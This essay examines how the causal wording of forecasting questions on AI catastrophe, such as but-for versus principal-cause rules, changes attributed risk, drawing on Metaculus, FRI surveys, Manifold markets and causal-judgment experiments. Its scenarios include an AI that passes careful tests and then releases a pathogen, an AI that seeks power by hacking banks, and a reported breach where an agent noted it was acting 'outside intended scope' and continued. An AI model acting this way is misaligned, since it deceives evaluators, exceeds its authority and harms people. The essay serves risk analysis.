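Metaculus' main question with but-for wording, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), opened in August 2024. An event counts if it would not have happened, or would have been "extremely unlikely", without "the substantial involvement of AI within one year prior to the event". An administrator applying this wording doesn't have to read the headlines or decide who was most to blame.

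The but-for wording comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022. For extinction to count as "due to AI", AI had to be the "direct or proximate cause" of the deaths, and the but-for clause spelled out what this covered. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of extinction "due to AI" from that tournament. It reports interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters about which earlier events would change their minds on whether AI will cause extinction by 2100.

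Lawyers usually treat but-for cause and proximate cause as separate tests. A but-for cause is anything the harm couldn't have happened without, while a proximate cause is also close enough to the harm for a court to hold someone responsible. If a murderer's grandparents had never met, the murder wouldn't have happened, but no court would call their meeting a proximate cause. FRI's definition uses the but-for test to explain proximate cause, so a forecaster who knows some law may read the definition more strictly than one who doesn't.

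### What the clause lets in

Intent is irrelevant, so deaths from a virus count as caused by AI if a cult that knows no biology got an AI system to design it. A war also counts if the generals could not have killed nearly everyone without AI weapons, even if every weapon did what they wanted.

The clause is hard to apply because "extremely unlikely" describes the disaster's chance without AI, not how much AI raised it. Suppose a team of trained virologists had a 10% chance of making a deadly virus by themselves, and AI raised it to 80%. Most people would say AI made a huge difference, but 10% isn't extremely unlikely, so the answer should be No. Now suppose AI raised a group of amateurs' chances from 0.1% to 1%, and they succeeded. The answer is probably Yes, although AI added less than one percentage point for the amateurs and 70 for the virologists.

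An administrator also has to imagine the world without AI, and can do so in more than one way. If an AI early-warning system sets off a nuclear war, the alternative could be a base with no warning system or one with older equipment and human operators. Older equipment can also produce false alarms. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged the report to be false.

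### What the one-year limit cuts off

Without a time limit, but-for wording could count causes from any point in the past. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines that an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2000, and that Transformers later contributed to severe harm. He argues that it would be odd to call the original system misaligned in hindsight. It would be just as odd to blame it for a catastrophe in 2060, and the one-year limit prevents this.

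The limit also excludes some cases that most people would want to include. If the cult finishes its virus and keeps it in a freezer for two years, AI's involvement is too old to count, unless AI also helped with the release. The same goes for a weapon that AI designed and people stockpiled.

The clause also leaves unclear when the year ends. Suppose an AI system starts a nuclear war in 2060, and famine takes until 2063 to bring the population below 5,000. AI was involved within the year if "the event" is the war, but may have played no part for three years if it is the moment the population falls below 5,000. Counting back from the start of the disaster is the sensible reading, but the clause doesn't require it.

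### The extinction forecast

The community prediction was 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. In January 2025, the question's page showed a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%, with 44 forecasters. If each forecast had equal weight, the 22 people in the upper half must have averaged at least 37%, while the other 22 were at 1% or below. These people disagree about what AI will do, since different readings of "but for" seem unlikely to produce a gap that wide.

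Forecasts also differed in FRI's 2022 tournament, where all the forecasters had the same definition. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

The 2% extinction forecast looks high next to the Ragnarök forecasts, which imply about a 2.6% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people. A 95% loss would leave about 400 million people alive, 80,000 times as many as 5,000. Perhaps forecasters think an AI system able to kill 95% of people would usually kill the rest. The broader causal wording might also raise the forecast, but far fewer people answered the extinction question, and they may be more worried.

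### Four catastrophes under four wordings

Consider four ways that a billion people could die:

- An AI system passes careful tests, then builds and releases a pathogen that nobody asked for.
- People who know no biology design a pathogen with an AI system and release it six months later.
- An AI early-warning system mistakes a research rocket for an attack, and officers who would otherwise have recognized the rocket launch nuclear missiles.
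- A government fears that its rival is about to build superintelligence and bombs the rival's data centers, and the rival responds with nuclear weapons.

The table shows how they would count under each wording if the facts were public and enough people survived to apply the rules. The weights are invented. They mean that out of every 100 global catastrophes, 15 would involve AI acting on its own, 20 would involve a pathogen that people designed with AI, and so on.

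| Catastrophe | Invented weight | Principal-cause | Malfunction | But-for | Reported attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts on its own | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People design a pathogen with AI | 20 | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Nuclear launch after a false AI warning | 10 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| War over AI supremacy | 15 | No | No | Unclear | No |
| No role for AI | 40 | No | No | No | No |
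| **Share due to AI** | | **15–45%** | **15–25%** | **45–60%** | **25–45%** |

The low end of each range counts only the clear Yes answers, and the high end adds the unclear ones.

Under malfunction wording, the false alarm is an unclear case because trusting the system may have been negligent. Großmann raises another difficulty. If nobody specified the intention beforehand, people can call almost any harmful result "unintended" afterwards. This was less of a problem in the Hugging Face breach because, according to an investigation he cites, one of the AI agents wrote during the attack that it was "outside intended scope" and then carried on.

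The war over AI supremacy is the hardest case for but-for wording. Without AI, there would have been no data centers to bomb and no race to win, so a literal reader would answer Yes. But the governments were fighting over AI, and no AI system did anything to start the war, so someone who takes "substantial involvement" to mean that AI has to do something would answer No.

With these weights, the share of catastrophes attributed to AI ranges from 15% to 60% depending only on the wording. Multiplying by the 35% headline forecast in the Ragnarök series gives a 5% to 21% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Because of the one-year limit, the but-for range would drop to 25–40% if the people with the pathogen had waited two years to release it.

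But the effect depends heavily on the weights. If a forecaster thinks nearly all the danger comes from AI acting on its own, and gives that case 50, the pathogen 4, the false alarm 3 and the supremacy war 3, all four wordings give a share between 50% and 60%. People can therefore mostly ignore the wording if they worry mainly about losing control of AI, but not if they worry about terrorists and wars.

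### How people judge cause

The table is based on the assumption that people who agree on the facts will answer differently if the wording changes. Carro and Lagnado have experimental evidence for this. They recruited people online in the UK and the US, had them read a story about an AI system hacking bank accounts, and asked how far the user and the system had each caused the losses, on separate scales from 0 to 100. They also asked how likely the losses would have been without the user, and how likely without the system. This is close to a but-for question, and a lower answer means that the participant judged the user or the system more necessary to the losses.

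In the second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story. The user told the system to make money by hacking banks, told it only to make money, or gave no such instruction. In the last version, the system decided by itself to seek power and stole the money to get it.

| Who chose what | User as cause | AI as cause | Likelihood without user | Likelihood without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
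| User chose goal and means | 82.0 | 62.2 | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 50.9 | 79.5 | 41.0 | 19.0 |
| AI chose goal and means | 48.0 | 78.1 | 48.3 | 29.1 |

When the user ordered the hack, people rated the user as much more of a cause than the AI. But they thought the theft would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, and the difference (24.0 versus 21.8) was not statistically significant. This is what you would expect if principal-cause and but-for wording give different answers about misuse. Most of these people would presumably have picked the user if asked for the main cause, while under a but-for rule they would have had no reason to treat the user and the AI differently.

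They might not have agreed that the AI passed FRI's version of the test, though, because a likelihood of 21.8 out of 100 is low but not "extremely unlikely". The average may also combine very different answers, some from people who thought the theft was impossible without AI and others from people who thought the user would have found another way.

The AI's rating as a cause changed little when it chose the goal as well as the means. The rating was 79.5 when the AI only chose to hack banks and 78.1 when it also decided to seek power. Researchers who worry about AI systems with their own goals care a great deal about this distinction, but it may not affect how the public assigns cause.

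In another study, with 160 recruits, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. When the AI ordered the hack, people still rated the human as more of a cause (about 83 to 57). When the AI asked only for money and the human thought of hacking, the human scored above 90 and the AI below 30. People therefore saw a human who ordered an AI to hack banks as the main cause, but not an AI that gave a human the same order. An administrator with the same instinct would be reluctant to name AI as the principal cause of a disaster that people carried out on its instructions.

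Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to the story, which lowered the user's rating but barely changed the AI's. In one version the developer had skipped security tests, and in the other it had seen that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. People rated the developer as a major cause in both versions. When the developer had skipped the tests, it scored about the same as the AI.

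Ratings also changed when another group read about the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the scenario where the user asked only for money, this description lowered the user's rating as a cause from 50.9 to 25.0, even though the user had done the same thing. This is a problem for principal-cause wording, because the answer may depend on how many companies and components the official report happens to list.

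The stories were about bank theft, and participants made no forecasts. People might assign cause differently after a billion deaths. The ratings also aren't shares of a total, so 82 and 62.2 don't mean that the user was 57% responsible. Still, the results suggest that principal-cause and but-for wording are most likely to give different answers in the pathogen case.

### Experts on AI's share of the danger

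FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, it asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. FRI calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

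It is less clear how much AI has to contribute for a catastrophe to count. FRI's report describes the event as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others. "Directly caused" might exclude the pathogen and would probably exclude the war over AI supremacy, while "AI-related" could include all four catastrophes in the table. With the invented weights, the two wordings give 25% and 60%, a gap almost as wide as the one between slow and rapid progress in the survey.

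Some experts' written reasons show that they were thinking about this. Those who gave AI a high share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others rejected that argument and treated the main non-AI dangers as serious risks in their own right.

Entanglement matters much more under some wordings than others. If every army and laboratory uses AI, every war and every engineered pandemic is AI-related. But AI wasn't necessary for a nuclear war that two countries would have fought anyway, even if their generals used AI to write the orders. Under but-for wording, the entanglement argument works only if AI made the catastrophe possible, or at least far more likely.

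The Ragnarök forecast of 25% in June 2026 was below even the experts' share for slow progress. You would expect this if "principally" excludes cases that the experts counted, but the surveys also used different thresholds. In the Ragnarök series, deaths must exceed births by more than 800 million. LEAP's threshold is for deaths among people alive at the start of the five years. Read literally, that includes the roughly 300 million who would have died anyway, so a catastrophe would have to kill only about 500 million more.

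### Markets that count misuse and markets that don't

Manifold has some markets on AI catastrophes that count misuse and others that exclude it. In early 2025, traders in a market that counted misuse and use in war gave a 32% chance that AI would cause at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030. Traders in a market that excluded systems following an authorized person's orders gave a lower chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 100,000 people before 2029, even though that death threshold was one-tenth as high.

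The difference may not be due to misuse alone, because the broader market also ran for a year longer, and a cyberattack could do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone. The narrower market had only 28 traders. Related markets had fewer than 15 each, and some of their prices were inconsistent. One gave a 55% chance of at least 1,000 deaths, while another gave a 56% chance of at least 10,000.

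A closer comparison is between Metaculus' question about smaller malfunctions and Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, since both have thresholds of about 100 deaths or $1 billion. The Manifold market's own but-for clause requires that the incident would not have happened without AI. The market excludes cases where people use AI merely as a tool, but it counts a disaster that a person orders if the AI does the detailed planning. The Metaculus question excludes negligence and anything a person ordered.

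The Manifold market has the lower forecast, although counting misuse should make it higher. In July 2025, it stood at 71% for an incident by the end of 2030. The Metaculus question stood at 80% that October, but its deadline is one year after Manifold's. The extra year could explain the gap, because Manifold's forecast was 16 points higher for its 2030 deadline than for its 2029 deadline. Manifold's market also requires a fairly advanced AI model, which Metaculus' question might not. These differences hide any effect of counting misuse.

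Forecasts can also differ a lot when the causal wording is practically the same. In early 2025, Manifold had two markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, one at 13% and the other at 5%. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 13% market, which may have attracted people who share his views. That market is also due to end without an answer in 2027. Traders will then get their stakes back but keep any profit or loss from earlier trades, so they are betting on how the price will move. If differences like these can more than double a forecast, a 10-point gap between two other markets is weak evidence that causal wording affects forecasts.

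A clean test would give forecasters the same threshold and deadline and randomly vary only the rule about cause. In a similar comparison of another kind of wording, FRI asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction. The median answer was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Wording probably affects experienced forecasters less, but it would be surprising if it had no effect.
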